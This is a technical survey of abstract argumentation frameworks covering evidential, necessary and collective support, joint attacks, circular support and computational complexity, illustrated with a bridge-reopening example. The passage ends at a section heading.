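*Semantics for Evidence-Based Argumentation* (Oren and Norman, 2008) requires chains of support to start from evidence. In its evidential systems, a *prima facie* argument can stand without support from other arguments, while a *standard* argument needs a chain of support that starts from a prima facie one. A special argument η (eta) represents the environment, and the prima facie arguments are the ones that η supports. Nothing attacks or supports η. The environment, η, also attacks nothing, because it would be pointless to include an argument that the environment refutes. An earlier sketch by Oren, Norman and Preece, in *Evidential Reasoning in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, used the empty set in place of η.

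Other arguments can still attack an argument that η supports, so η can support a default assumption as well as the reading of an infallible sensor. In Oren and Norman's example, one witness says that a man flew by waving his arms on a dark night, and another says that he did not. The darkness gives reason to reject both statements. Without them, nothing supports the claim that the man flew, so a reasoner accepts only that it was dark. If the witnesses disagree about a bird instead, the reasoner also accepts that it flew, because η supports the default that birds fly.

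Some critics had called support redundant, arguing that an argument would not be in the framework unless somebody had some support for it. Oren and Norman think this is a fair objection to the earlier bipolar frameworks, but not to theirs, where a standard argument must be more than present and unattacked to be accepted. Polberg and Oren (2014), in *Revisiting Support in Abstract Argumentation Systems*, give the example of a criminal trial, where a court cannot convict merely because nobody has refuted the accusation.

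The definition of support has to rule out arguments that serve as their own evidence. In Polberg and Oren's corrected version, an argument *a* has *evidential support* from a set S if *a* is η, or if some non-empty subset of S supports *a* and every member of that subset has evidential support from S with *a* removed. The 2008 wording sometimes required support for η, which nothing can provide, so if η supported *a* and *b*, which jointly supported *c*, then *c* wrongly counted as unsupported.

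A set S carries out an *evidence-supported attack* on *a* if some subset of S attacks *a* and every member of that subset has evidential support from S. An argument without evidence therefore cannot attack anything. An evidence-supported attack is *minimal* if no smaller subset of S also carries it out, so it contains only the attacking arguments and just enough support to trace them back to evidence.

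An argument *a* is *acceptable* with respect to S if it meets two conditions:

- *a* has evidential support from S.
- For every minimal evidence-supported attack on *a*, S carries out an evidence-supported attack on at least one member of the attacking set.

The second condition lets a reasoner answer an attacker by attacking only the evidence behind it, a defence that Dung's theory lacks. Admissible, preferred and grounded extensions are then defined as in Dung's theory.

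In the bridge example, let L, M and X be prima facie, let L and M each support S2, and let X attack L. The grounded extension contains η, X, M and S2. Without M, it contains only η and X, because the only remaining chain of support for S2 runs through L.

The result depends heavily on which arguments count as prima facie. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex point out that if all of them do, the support relation has no effect and the semantics reduces to Dung's. In that case, "The bridge can reopen" would again survive the loss of S2.

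### The same graph with different evidence

Oren and Norman illustrate their definitions with a graph of four arguments, which Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex work through for different sets of prima facie arguments. (They restrict attack and support to single arguments and leave η out of the graph.) The letters could stand for the following claims:

- *a*, "a bystander saw the deck sag during the test", supports *b*
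- *b*, "the deck is too weak", attacks *d*
- *c*, "the video of the test shows the deck staying level", supports *d* and attacks *a*
- *d*, "the deck carries the load"

Suppose first that *a* and *c* are prima facie. The only minimal evidence-supported attack on *d* is {*a*, *b*}, because *b* depends on the bystander's report, *a*. The video, *c*, attacks *a* and supports *d*, so *d* is acceptable with respect to {*c*}, and {*c*, *d*} is the largest admissible set. Nothing attacks *b*, but no admissible set contains it, because *b* depends on *a* and nothing defends *a* against *c*.

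If *b* is also prima facie, perhaps because an inspector measured the deck, then {*b*} is by itself a minimal attack on *d*. Discrediting the bystander no longer defends *d*, and nothing attacks *b*, so *d* belongs to no admissible set. The largest admissible set is now {*b*, *c*}, so the conclusion changes from the deck being sound to it being too weak, even though the arrows are the same.

If *c* were the only prima facie argument, neither *a* nor *b* would have any evidence behind it. The attack from *b* would then not count, so *d* would not need the video's attack on the bystander.

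### One supporter or all of them

With *a* and *c* as the prima facie arguments, necessary support also gives {*c*, *d*}, because *b* and *d* have one supporter each. The two notions differ when an argument has several supporters.

Under evidential support, an argument needs at least one unbroken chain of support from the evidence. Under necessary support, an argument fails if any of its supporters is missing. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex therefore describe evidential support as a weak form of necessary support. If *a* and *c* both support a standard argument *b*, accepting *b* requires accepting *a* or *c* under the evidential reading, and both under the necessary reading. If *b* is prima facie, the evidential reading requires neither.

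Evidential support therefore suits S2, which needs a test or a model, but not C, "the bridge can reopen", if each arrow comes from a single argument. A sound inspection of the cables would be enough to keep C supported even after the deck had failed. Oren and Norman's full system avoids this by letting a set of arguments jointly support another.

### Can one kind of support express the other?

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex argue that necessary support cannot express evidential support, even when every support comes from a single argument. They add an argument *e*, which could be "a crack runs across the deck", to the four-argument graph, with a support arrow from *e* to *b*. They treat the arguments without supporters, *a*, *c* and *e*, as prima facie. This seems the most favourable case for a translation, since an argument without supporters can also be accepted under necessary support.

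Under the evidential reading, the crack is enough to support *b*. The set {*b*, *e*} attacks *d*, nothing attacks either member, and the largest admissible set is {*b*, *c*, *e*}. Under the necessary reading, *b* needs both the bystander and the crack. The video's attack on *a* is therefore also a secondary attack on *b*, so {*b*, *c*, *e*} is conflicting and {*c*, *d*} is admissible. A reasoner using this reading would declare the deck sound despite the crack, because a bystander was mistaken. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex concluded that one bipolar framework cannot handle evidential support alongside necessary or deductive support.

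Polberg and Oren replied with a translation that relies on a later version of Nouioua's frameworks with necessities. In that version, a set can be necessary for an argument, meaning that a reasoner who accepts the argument must also accept at least one member of the set. The argument *b* now has the single requirement {*a*, *e*} instead of separate requirements *a* and *e*. The crack (*e*) meets it, so {*b*, *c*, *e*} is admissible again.

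In general, an argument in such a framework needs at least one member of every set necessary for it, whereas in an evidential system it needs every member of at least one supporting set. Translating between these conditions is like rewriting a logical formula from an "and" of "ors" into an "or" of "ands". If an argument needs *a* or *b*, and also needs *c*, its supporting sets in the evidential system are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*}.

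The translation from necessities to evidential systems works for every framework of Nouioua's later kind. η supports the arguments that need nothing, and only those. Polberg and Oren prove that the admissible, preferred, complete, grounded and stable sets then correspond, apart from the addition of η. (A *complete* extension is an admissible set that contains everything it defends.)

In the other direction, they prove the result only for evidential systems in which every attack comes from a single argument, since frameworks with necessities have no joint attacks. They expect that joint attacks would require auxiliary arguments. The translation also has to treat two kinds of argument with care:

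- An argument that nothing supports, not even η, is unacceptable in an evidential system. In a framework with necessities it would need nothing and could stand. The translation therefore makes it necessary for itself.
- An argument may have support from η and from something else, like the bird that flies by default and according to a witness. If the translation dropped η, only the witness would remain, and the argument would fall with the witness. So η has to stay in the graph as an ordinary argument.

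Polberg and Oren present their result as a correction, but the example with the crack still holds for the frameworks it was about. "At least one of these" can be translated if a requirement can refer to a set, but not if every arrow is a separate requirement.

### When support runs in a circle

Making an argument necessary for itself disables it only because frameworks with necessities exclude circular support. Circles of two or more arguments are easier to overlook. Let *a* be "the deck gauge is accurate" and *b* be "the computer model of the deck is accurate". The engineer trusts the gauge because its readings match the model, and trusts the model because its predictions match the gauge. So *a* and *b* support each other, nothing else supports either, and nothing attacks them.

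In an evidential system, a reasoner can accept neither *a* nor *b*, because tracing the support for *a* leads to *b* and back to *a*, but never to η.

Frameworks with necessities give the same result without a special argument for evidence. A set is *coherent* if each member is the last argument in some sequence of members where the first argument needs no support and, for each later argument, every set it needs has a member earlier in the sequence. Neither *a* nor *b* can start such a sequence, so no coherent set contains either of them. Admissible sets must be coherent, so they can't contain *a* or *b* either.

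Alfano and colleagues obtain this result in their 2024 work on cyclic supports by adding one clause to their definition of defeat. An argument is defeated if a path of support arrows leads from it back to itself, whatever else the reasoner accepts. Anything that needs a defeated argument is defeated too. They compare this with logic programs, where the rules "*a* if *b*" and "*b* if *a*" have a smallest model in which *a* and *b* are both false.

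The plain reduction to attacks accepts both claims. Every implied attack starts from a direct attack, and this graph has none, so the reduction adds no attacks. Without the support arrows, *a* and *b* are unattacked, and the grounded extension is {*a*, *b*}. Implied attacks can spread a rejection along support arrows only after a direct attack, and a lack of evidence is not an attack. Alfano and colleagues therefore use the plain reduction only where supports contain no cycles. A longer translation to an attack framework, through a logic program, does handle cycles.

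The error can affect arguments well outside the circle. In one of their examples, *a* and *b* support each other, *b* supports *c*, *c* attacks *d*, *d* attacks *e*, and *e* supports *f*, with all supports necessary. Under their definitions, *c* is rejected along with *a* and *b*, so *d* has no effective attacker and the only extension is {*d*}. Under the plain reduction, *c* is unattacked and defeats *d*, which defends *e* and *f*, so the grounded extension is {*a*, *b*, *c*, *e*, *f*}.

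To get {*d*}, a reasoner must also apply the ban on circular arguments to opponents. Polberg (2014), in *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, distinguishes what "I can claim" from what "my opponent can claim". Evidential systems and frameworks with necessities exclude circular arguments from both. A reasoner who excluded them only from their own position would still have to answer *c*, and because they could not, they would accept nothing in this example.

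Outside evidence can make the arguments in a circle of support acceptable, but only under some interpretations of support. Suppose the engineer has also tested the model on another bridge, so that η now supports *b*. In an evidential system, *b* no longer depends on the gauge and can in turn support *a*, so both are accepted even though the supports still form a circle. In the frameworks of Alfano and colleagues, each support is a separate requirement, so adding a supporter of *b* changes nothing. The model and the gauge still depend on each other, and both remain defeated.

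### Should circular support always fail?

Polberg reports no consensus on how to treat support cycles, and says there are arguments for and against every treatment. The restaurant menu example of Alfano and colleagues gives a reason to hesitate before excluding circular support. In the example, white wine needs fish, and in a later version fish also needs white wine. This circle removes both from every preferred extension, leaving meat with red wine as the only pairing. Yet a restaurant could choose to serve fish and white wine only together. The arrows here represent which items must go together, and it is harmless for that requirement to be mutual. Excluding circular support makes sense for the gauge and the model, where the arrows are reasons to believe something.

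Tang (2026), in *Evidential-Based Higher-Order Set Argumentation Framework*, defends a more tolerant position. Tang defines a strict semantics, which rejects both members of an unsupported circle, and a labelling that depends only on each argument's immediate attackers and supporters. In the labelling, an argument is true if every attack on it fails and at least one of its supports succeeds. It is false if some attack succeeds or every support fails, and undecided otherwise. Two arguments whose only support is each other can be both true, both false or both undecided. If a framework has no support cycles, the labelling and the strict semantics agree.

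Tang's motivation is that evidence may arrive later. Tang argues that when Einstein proposed relativity, experimental evidence was missing but some physicists supported the theory, and calling it false would have been premature. This is a good reason to leave a claim undecided, but a weaker reason to allow "true". Tang's preferred labellings accept as much as possible, so they make both members of the circle true.

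### Where a debate tree has to stop

Tang shows that, under the strict semantics, an argument has evidential support exactly when it has a finite *support tree*. The argument is at the root, each node's children jointly support it, and every leaf is prima facie. A debate in which claims rest on subclaims has the same structure if its leaves are statements the judge can check. A checkable leaf acts as a prima facie argument. It needs no further subclaims, but the other debater can still attack it.

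A tree drawn during a debate can hide a circle, because each statement gets a new node. A debater might defend the gauge by citing the model, then defend the model by citing the gauge, and so on, in slightly different words each time. A judge who checks only whether each claim follows from the ones directly below it would find nothing wrong, just as Tang's labelling allows both claims to be true. If the debate ends after a fixed number of turns and the judge takes the last statement on trust, the circle rests on a prima facie argument that nobody checked. To prevent this, the judge must be able to check the last statement without relying on any claim above it.

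## How can a framework say that several subclaims must hold together?

The statement "C holds if and only if S1, S2 and S3 all hold" has two parts. Three separate necessary supports express the "only if" part, that nobody can accept C, "the bridge can reopen", without accepting all three subclaims. They don't express the "if" part, that anyone who accepts all three subclaims must also accept C. A reasoner could therefore accept all three and still not accept C when W, the flooded approach road, attacked it. That result is reasonable only if the three subclaims were not meant to be sufficient for C.

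The "if" half needs a single support from the set {S1, S2, S3} that takes effect only when a reasoner accepts every member. Separate deductive supports are too strong, because they would make each subclaim sufficient on its own.

### Attacks from sets of arguments

*A generalization of Dung's Abstract Framework for Argumentation* (Nielsen and Parsons, 2006) allows a set of arguments to attack a single argument. In its example, the argument under attack is that Joe has no arms, so he cannot use a hammer, so he did not hammer a nail into Jack's antique coffee table. "Joe does not like Jack" and "there is a nail in Jack's coffee table" together make a case that he did, so they attack the argument jointly, though neither attacks it alone.

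In Dung's theory, one would have to merge the two into a single argument with "and". Nielsen and Parsons object that another argument could then defeat "Joe does not like Jack" without affecting the merged argument, so a reasoner would accept a conjunction while rejecting one of its parts.

A *collective attack* is a pair (T, h), where T is a set of arguments and h is a single argument. A set attacks h if it contains every member of some such T. Attacking one member of T is therefore enough to defend h against T. Dung's other definitions do not change, and Nielsen and Parsons prove a counterpart of every result in his paper.

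They see no need for attacks on sets. If the attackers rule out every member of a set, one can draw a separate attack on each member. If the attackers rule out only the combination, one can move all but one of its members to the attacking side. For example, if W rules out accepting S1, S2 and S3 together, then {W, S2, S3} attacks S1.

Dimopoulos, Dvořák and colleagues, in *Sets Attacking Sets in Abstract Argumentation*, find this encoding too restrictive. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all want to ride a tandem with two seats. The encoding, applied to each of the three in turn, correctly allows any two of them to ride. But a reasoner cannot accept "Alice rides" and leave open who joins her. Bob, Carol and the two-seat limit jointly attack Alice's claim, and the reasoner can defend it only by naming her companion, which rules out the third person. Dimopoulos and colleagues therefore also study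 attacks on a set as a whole that do not attack its smaller subsets. With such attacks, a grounded extension may not exist.

### Bipolar set-based frameworks

*Capturing Non-flat Assumption-based Argumentation with Bipolar SETAFs* (Berthold, Rapberger and Ulbricht, 2024) adds support from sets of arguments. A *bipolar set-based framework* is a triple ⟨A, R_att, R_sup⟩, where A is a finite set of arguments and both relations consist of pairs (T, h) of a set of arguments T and a single argument h. If T is empty, the attack or support always applies.

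Support here is deductive, so if a set T supports an argument h, a reasoner who accepts all of T must accept h. The *closure* of a set E, written cl(E), is formed by adding every argument that some subset of E supports, and repeating until nothing new appears. E is *closed* if it equals its closure. If the only support is ({S1, S2, S3}, C), the set {S1, S2} is closed, but the closure of {S1, S2, S3} also contains C.

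A set E *defends* an argument *a* if E attacks every closed set that attacks *a*. Only closed attackers matter because an opponent must also accept what follows from their position. Suppose a faulty gauge always sets off an alarm, so X supports V, "the alarm went off", and the log shows no alarm (N). N attacks V, which is in the closure of {X}, so N defends S2 against X. If the alarm works only when somebody has switched it on (Z), then X and Z support V jointly. The closure of {X} no longer contains V, so N no longer defends S2. Accepting Z doesn't help the defender, because the opponent doesn't have to accept it.

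The remaining definitions resemble Dung's, except that an *admissible* set must also be closed. A complete extension is still an admissible set that contains everything it defends, and a *grounded* extension is a complete extension that contains no smaller one.

Berthold, Blümel and Rapberger (2025) explain in *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* that the closure requirement exposes hidden conflicts. Two arguments with no attackers may each be acceptable alone but not together, because they jointly support an argument that attacks itself.

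These frameworks were originally meant to represent assumption-based argumentation in its general form, in which some assumptions can follow from others. Arrows between single arguments are not enough to represent this form, because an assumption may follow only from several others together. The 2024 paper gives translations in both directions between these frameworks and assumption-based argumentation that preserve the extensions.

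### When the joint conclusion fails

Berthold, Blümel and colleagues (2026), in *Splitting Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks and Supports*, give an example with six arguments, *a* to *f*. It contains one support and three attacks:

- *a* and *b* jointly support *c*
- *f* attacks *c*
- *d* and *e* jointly attack *f*
- *c* attacks *d*

A reasoner who accepts both *a* and *b* must accept *c*, and must then defend *c* against *f*. Only *d* and *e* together attack *f*. But *c* attacks *d*, so no conflict-free set contains *c*, *d* and *e*. Therefore no admissible set contains *c*, and none contains both *a* and *b*. The admissible sets are ∅, {*a*}, {*b*}, {*e*}, {*a*, *e*} and {*b*, *e*}.

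None of these is complete. Nothing attacks *a*, *b* or *e*, so every set defends all three, and a complete set would have to contain them. It would then also contain *c*, which it cannot defend. So there is no complete extension, and therefore no grounded extension. This cannot happen in Dung's theory, where adding an argument that an admissible set defends always gives another admissible set. Here {*a*, *e*} defends *b*, but adding *b* brings in *c*, and the resulting set is not admissible.

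The flooded road has the same effect on the bridge. Suppose W attacks C, the set {S1, S2, S3} supports C, and there are no other attacks or supports. C cannot be in an admissible set, because nothing attacks W. A reasoner can accept W and any two of the subclaims, so there are three preferred extensions, but there is no complete or grounded extension.

If a valid inference has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false, but logic alone does not identify which. Similarly, the framework rules out the combination of S1, S2 and S3 but treats the three alike. It also gives no priority to options that give up fewer premises. In an example from the 2024 paper, *a* and *b* jointly support a self-attacking argument *d*, and so do *a* and *c*. Giving up *a* alone removes both problems, while keeping *a* means giving up both *b* and *c*, yet {*a*} and {*b*, *c*} are both preferred extensions.

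In the flooded-road example, all three premises may be true, in which case the mistake is assuming that they are enough for the bridge to reopen. A support in these frameworks is not an argument, so a reasoner can't reject it. But one can add the inference as a further premise, I, "a bridge that meets these three conditions can reopen", and let {S1, S2, S3, I} support C. The framework then has four preferred extensions, each with W and three of the four premises. One of them is {W, S1, S2, S3}, the natural answer if the repair was sound, but singling it out requires an argument against I.

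### Getting a cautious answer back

The lack of a grounded extension is awkward for a cautious reasoner, who might want to accept W and suspend judgement on the subclaims. Berthold and colleagues try two ways to fix this in the 2024 paper.

Their first repair weakens closure, so that a set must contain an argument it supports only if it also defends that argument. This guarantees at least one admissible set, which the original definitions do not. (If the empty set supports *a*, and a self-attacking argument *b* attacks *a*, then under those definitions even the empty set is inadmissible, because its closure contains *a*.) But a reasoner can now accept S1, S2 and S3 together without accepting C, because nothing defends C against W. This loses the "if" half, so Berthold and colleagues reject the repair. The 2025 paper shows that the weaker closure has all the basic properties its authors ask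 for when combined with *strong admissibility*, under which no argument may help to defend itself. This combination still does not restore the "if" half.

The second repair keeps closure and makes defence stricter. E now defends *a* only if it defends, in the old sense, everything in the closure of E ∪ {*a*}. The set {W, S1, S2} no longer defends S3, because adding S3 would bring in C, so the set counts as complete. Under this definition, any framework with an admissible set also has a complete one, and every preferred extension is complete. But the bridge example now has three grounded extensions, one for each pair of subclaims, so "grounded" no longer means a single cautious position.

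The encoding of Nielsen and Parsons gives a single cautious answer here. It replaces the support with three collective attacks, from {W, S2, S3} on S1, from {W, S1, S3} on S2, and from {W, S1, S2} on S3. These are the collective counterpart of mediated attacks. Since F(∅) = {W} and F({W}) = {W}, the grounded extension is {W}, so a reasoner accepts the flood and leaves all three subclaims undecided. As in the tandem example, the drawback is that {W, S1} is not admissible, so somebody who wants to accept the cable inspection has to choose between the deck and the steel.

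### Both halves in one framework

Collective support alone does not solve the problem of the faulty gauge. If X attacks S2 and the only support is ({S1, S2, S3}, C), the grounded extension is {X, S1, S3, C}. Nothing attacks C, so the bridge reopens, as it did in the graph with attacks only.

One way to add the "only if" half is to include the secondary attack from X to C that necessary support implies. The table compares four ways of drawing the graph. In the second column, X is the only attacker and attacks S2. In the third, W is the only attacker and attacks C.

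| Supports for C | If the gauge was faulty (X) | If the road is flooded (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate necessary supports | C falls | All three subclaims stand |
| Three separate deductive supports | C stands | All three subclaims fall |
| One collective deductive support | C stands | At most two subclaims can stand together |
| One collective deductive support, plus secondary attacks | C falls | At most two subclaims can stand together |

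The last row matches "if and only if". We can also express this by reversing the necessary supports, so that C deductively supports each subclaim, and keeping the collective support. Under the ordinary definitions, however, this leaves no complete extension when X attacks S2. Nothing attacks C directly, so every set defends it, but a set containing C must also contain S2, which conflicts with X. Under the stricter form of defence, C is not defended because its closure contains the undefended S2, and the only complete extension is {X, S1, S3}.

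### An AND of ORs and an OR of ANDs

S2 needs a load test (L) or an engineering model (M), so a full account of the bridge must combine "all of these" with "at least one of these". Sets can express this combination in two ways.

*AFs with Necessities* (Nouioua, 2013) uses an AND of ORs, in which an argument needs at least one member of every set necessary for it. Evidential systems and bipolar set-based frameworks use an OR of ANDs, in which one complete supporting set is enough.

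The bridge looks like this in both notations:

| Claim | Sets necessary for it | Sets that support it |
|---|---|---|
| C | {S1}, {S2}, {S3} | {S1, S2, S3} |
| S2 | {L, M} | {L}, {M} |

For C, the necessity version has three sets with one member each, and the evidential version has one set with three members. For S2, the necessity version has one set containing L and M, and the evidential version has a separate set for each. In the evidential version, η (the special argument for evidence) also supports S1, S3, L, M and X, which need nothing in the necessity version. If X attacks L, S2 and C still stand in both versions as long as M does. If M is missing too, S2 and C fall in both. Neither single deductive supports nor single necessary supports could give this result.

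Neither version includes the "if" half, so when W attacks C, a reasoner can accept S1, S2 and S3 and still reject C. Berthold and colleagues (2024) distinguish evidential support, which an argument must have, from their own kind of support, which a reasoner must follow. They leave a formalism that covers both to future work. Secondary attacks supply the "if" half for C, but they can't make S2 unacceptable for lack of evidence.

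Polberg and Oren prove that, in either notation, deleting any set that contains a smaller set for the same argument does not change the extensions. If {S1, S2, S3} supports C, then a second supporting set that adds "the paint is dry" to those three is redundant. Likewise, if {L} is necessary for S2, then {L, M} adds no further requirement.

The choice of notation can greatly affect how many sets a framework needs. Suppose that C has 20 subclaims, each of which needs one of two tests, and that the graph leaves out the subclaims and connects C directly to the tests. The AND of ORs needs 20 sets of two tests. The OR of ANDs needs a separate set for every way of choosing one test per subclaim, which makes 2^20, or 1,048,576. If the graph keeps the subclaims as nodes, it needs only 41 supporting sets, one for C and two for each subclaim. The OR of ANDs is smaller if C instead has 20 alternative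 cases with two premises each. It then needs 20 supporting sets, while the AND of ORs needs over a million.

*Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation* (2024) shows that translating general assumption-based argumentation into frameworks with support between single arguments, rather than from sets of arguments, can produce exponentially many arguments.

### The cost of reasoning with collective support

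Checking a defence could be slow, because a single argument may have exponentially many closed attackers. The 2024 paper shows that E defends *a* exactly when, for every attack (T, *a*), E attacks some member of cl(T). This test needs only one closure per attack, and each closure takes polynomial time to compute. A program can therefore check quickly whether a given set is admissible, complete or stable.

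Finding such a set is harder. Deciding whether any admissible set contains a given argument is NP-complete, so all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether every preferred extension contains it is harder still, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Collective support makes neither problem harder than it is in Dung's theory. General assumption-based argumentation is harder, but this comparison assumes a finished framework and doesn't count the work of building it from rules.

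The grounded extension is the exception. In Dung's theory, a step-by-step computation finds it quickly. With collective support, this computation can run into a conflict, as it does in the flooded road example, so a program must search for complete sets and check that they are minimal. Berthold and colleagues classify the problem as DP-complete, which makes a fast general method unlikely.

*Splitting* is a way to reduce the search. One cuts the framework into two parts, computes the extensions of the first, then adjusts the second for each result and evaluates it. In the 2026 paper, Berthold and colleagues extend this method to collective attacks and supports. Attacks may cross the cut only from the first part to the second.

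The adjustment has to preserve the effect of supports. If W is in the first part and C and its subclaims are in the second, the usual method for attack-only frameworks would accept W and delete C. But then {S1, S2, S3} would support nothing and count as closed, so a reasoner could accept all three. The new method keeps C in the second part and adds an attack on it from the empty set, so C can never be accepted and its three subclaims still cannot all be accepted together.

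Supports may cross the cut only from the second part to the first, as the alarm example shows. If the first part contains X and S2 and the second contains V and N, X defeats S2 in the first part alone. In the whole framework, however, N defends S2 by attacking V, which X supports. The support from X to V lets the second part affect the first, so evaluating the first part alone gives the wrong answer. When a cut separates a claim from its subclaims, the method therefore has to evaluate the claim first and then restrict which subclaims a reasoner can accept together.

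For admissible, complete and stable sets, splitting finds exactly the extensions of the whole framework. For preferred and grounded extensions, every result is correct, but some may be missing if supports cross the cut. This is because the method fixes a largest or smallest set in the first part, and an extension of the whole framework may contain a different one. Grounded extensions can be missed even if only attacks cross the cut.

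The adjustments do not make the second part exponentially larger. But splitting helps only if the framework has a suitable cut, and the method does not yet handle attacks or supports that cross in the wrong direction. Berthold and colleagues have not implemented the method. The average speed-up of 60% they cite comes from experiments on Dung's frameworks, which have neither collective attacks nor supports.

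## How is a tree of AND and OR claims evaluated, and can attacks alone do it?

In the frameworks described so far, a reader has to combine every arrow or set that points at C to find out when C is accepted. One can also write the rule for accepting C on the node itself.

### Putting the rule on the node

Brewka and Woltran (2010) proposed graphs of this kind in *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*. An *abstract dialectical framework* consists of a set of statements, a set of links between them, and an *acceptance condition* for each statement. A link from r to s means only that the status of s depends on that of r. The acceptance condition of s assigns "in" or "out" to each subset of the statements with links into s. If the value is "in", s is accepted when all the statements in that subset are accepted and the others with links into s are not. A statement with n incoming links has 2^(2^n) possible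 conditions, or 256 for three links.

A condition is usually easier to write as a logical formula, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". In Brewka and Woltran's example, a person is innocent unless she is a murderer, a killer is a murderer unless she acted in self-defence, and self-defence needs a witness who is not known to be a liar. "Murderer" has the condition "killer ∧ ¬self-defence", and "self-defence" has the condition "witness ∧ ¬liar". If she killed someone and a witness not known to be a liar speaks for her, self-defence is accepted, "murderer" is rejected, and she is innocent.

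Dung's theory is the special case in which every condition has the form ¬r1 ∧ … ∧ ¬rn, where r1 to rn are the attackers. An argument without attackers is always accepted because its condition is empty.

Brewka and Woltran call the statements with links into a statement s its "parents". In a tree with the main claim at the top, these are the children of s. C is an AND node with the condition S1 ∧ S2 ∧ S3, and S2 is an OR node with the condition L ∨ M.

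If a node also has attackers, its condition must specify whether support or attack prevails. *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks. An Overview* (Brewka, Ellmauthaler and colleagues, 2017) lists five possibilities for a node with two supporters and one attacker. Here they are for S2, with E ("a crack runs across the deck") as the attacker.

| Condition for S2 | S2 is accepted if |
|---|---|
| ¬E ∧ (L ∧ M) | there is no crack, and both the test and the model are favourable |
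| ¬E ∧ (L ∨ M) | there is no crack, and at least one of them is favourable |
| ¬E ∨ (L ∧ M) | there is no crack, or both are favourable |
| ¬E ∨ (L ∨ M) | there is no crack, or at least one is favourable |
| (¬E ∧ (L ∨ M)) ∨ (L ∧ M) | more supporters than attackers are accepted |

The second condition suits S2 best. The third and fourth would declare an uncracked deck sound even if nobody had tested or modelled it.

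Rules on nodes also make implied attacks unnecessary. Brewka and Woltran describe someone who plans to swim in the afternoon. Clouds support "it will rain", which attacks the plan, but wind is reliably forecast to blow the clouds away. If the condition for rain is "clouds ∧ ¬wind", a reasoner accepts the clouds, the wind and the swim. A framework with supported attacks would add an attack from the clouds to the swim, so the reasoner could not accept all three.

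The conditions for the whole bridge example are:

- C: S1 ∧ S2 ∧ S3
- S2: L ∨ M
- L: ¬X
- X: ¬Y
- S1, S3, M and Y: always accepted

A statement is accepted if and only if its condition holds, so the rule for C covers both directions of "C holds if and only if its subclaims do". If W, the flooded approach road, attacks C, the rule becomes ¬W ∧ S1 ∧ S2 ∧ S3. Accepting W then means rejecting C but doesn't affect the three subclaims, because values pass only from the subclaims up to C. With collective support, by contrast, a reasoner who accepted W could keep at most two of the subclaims.

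### From the leaves to the root

Some claims are neither established nor refuted, so the evaluation needs a third value, "undecided". Brewka and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with every statement undecided. Each round substitutes the values of the settled statements into every statement's condition. A statement is accepted if its condition is then true whichever of the undecided statements turn out to be true, rejected if its condition is false in every such case, and left undecided otherwise. The rounds continue until nothing changes. If the framework contains only attacks, the statements accepted at the end form Dung's grounded extension.

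A finite tree needs only one pass, from the leaves up:

1. Give each leaf its value.
2. Choose a node whose children all have values. An AND node is rejected if any child is rejected, accepted if all are accepted, and undecided otherwise. An OR node is accepted if any child is accepted, rejected if all are rejected, and undecided otherwise.
3. If the node has attackers that override its support, it is accepted only if step 2 accepts it and every attacker is rejected. It is rejected if step 2 rejects it or any attacker is accepted. Otherwise it is undecided.
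4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the root has a value.

A statement with no incoming links has a constant condition, so it is always accepted or always rejected. To leave a leaf M undecided, one can give it the condition M, so that it depends on itself. Brewka and colleagues use such a statement as a guess that may be accepted or rejected, and the cautious procedure leaves it undecided.

In the bridge example, Y is accepted, so X is rejected and L is accepted. M is also accepted, so both routes to S2 hold. S1 and S3 are accepted, and so is C. The table shows what happens when one leaf changes and the others stay accepted.

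| Change | L | S2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y rejected | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| Y undecided | undecided | accepted | accepted |
| M rejected or undecided | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| S1 or S3 rejected | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| S1 or S3 undecided | accepted | accepted | undecided |

Changing Y or M alone never affects C, because the other still supports S2. If both are rejected, so are S2 and C. If Y is rejected and M is undecided, S2 and C are undecided. If S1 is then rejected, C is rejected even though S2 is still undecided.

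In a tree, each undecided leaf can turn out either way independently of the others, so the single pass accepts C exactly when C would be accepted however those leaves were settled. This no longer holds when one leaf feeds two branches. Suppose the engineer has an old gauge and a new one, both accurate, and nobody remembers which one the load test used. "The test used the old gauge, which is accurate" and "the test used the new gauge, which is accurate" are both undecided, so an OR node above them is undecided too, even though the test must have used an accurate gauge.

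### How much of a tree can be skipped

Polberg calls a partial assignment of values *decisive* for a node if it fixes the value of the node's condition, whatever values the other nodes it depends on take. For example, if a node has the condition "if *b* then *d*", rejecting *b* is decisive, so there is no need to evaluate *d*. One rejected child is decisive for an AND node and one accepted child for an OR node, so everything below the other children can be skipped.

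Once a reasoner accepts M, the dispute about the gauge no longer affects C, so the reasoner can leave L, X and Y unexamined. Accepting C then requires accepting three of the four leaves (S1, S3 and M). Rejecting either S1 or S3 is enough to reject C.

The number of leaves that can be skipped grows with the tree. A tree with ten levels of branching, two children per node, and alternating AND and OR levels has 1,024 leaves. Accepting or rejecting the root requires both children at five of the levels and only one at the other five, so 2^5 = 32 leaves are enough to fix its value. If every node were an AND node, one rejected leaf would be enough to reject the root, but accepting it would require all 1,024 leaves to be accepted. These figures assume that the evaluator already knows which leaves to examine.

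Decisive values are easy to recognise in AND and OR nodes but not in arbitrary formulas. Brewka and Woltran prove that checking whether a given set is the grounded result is coNP-hard in general, because it can require showing that a formula is true under every assignment. The problem becomes easy if every link is known to be either supporting or attacking. They call a link *supporting* if accepting its source never turns the target from accepted to rejected, and *attacking* if it never turns the target from rejected to accepted. It is then enough to test the worst case, in which every undecided supporter is rejected and every undecided attacker is accepted. If the condition still holds, the node is accepted. (The printed proof swaps supporters and attackers at this step, but the result is correct.) All the conditions in the bridge example use only supporting or attacking links. "Exactly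 one of *a* and *b*" does not, because whether *a* helps or harms the target depends on *b*.

### Building AND and OR out of attacks

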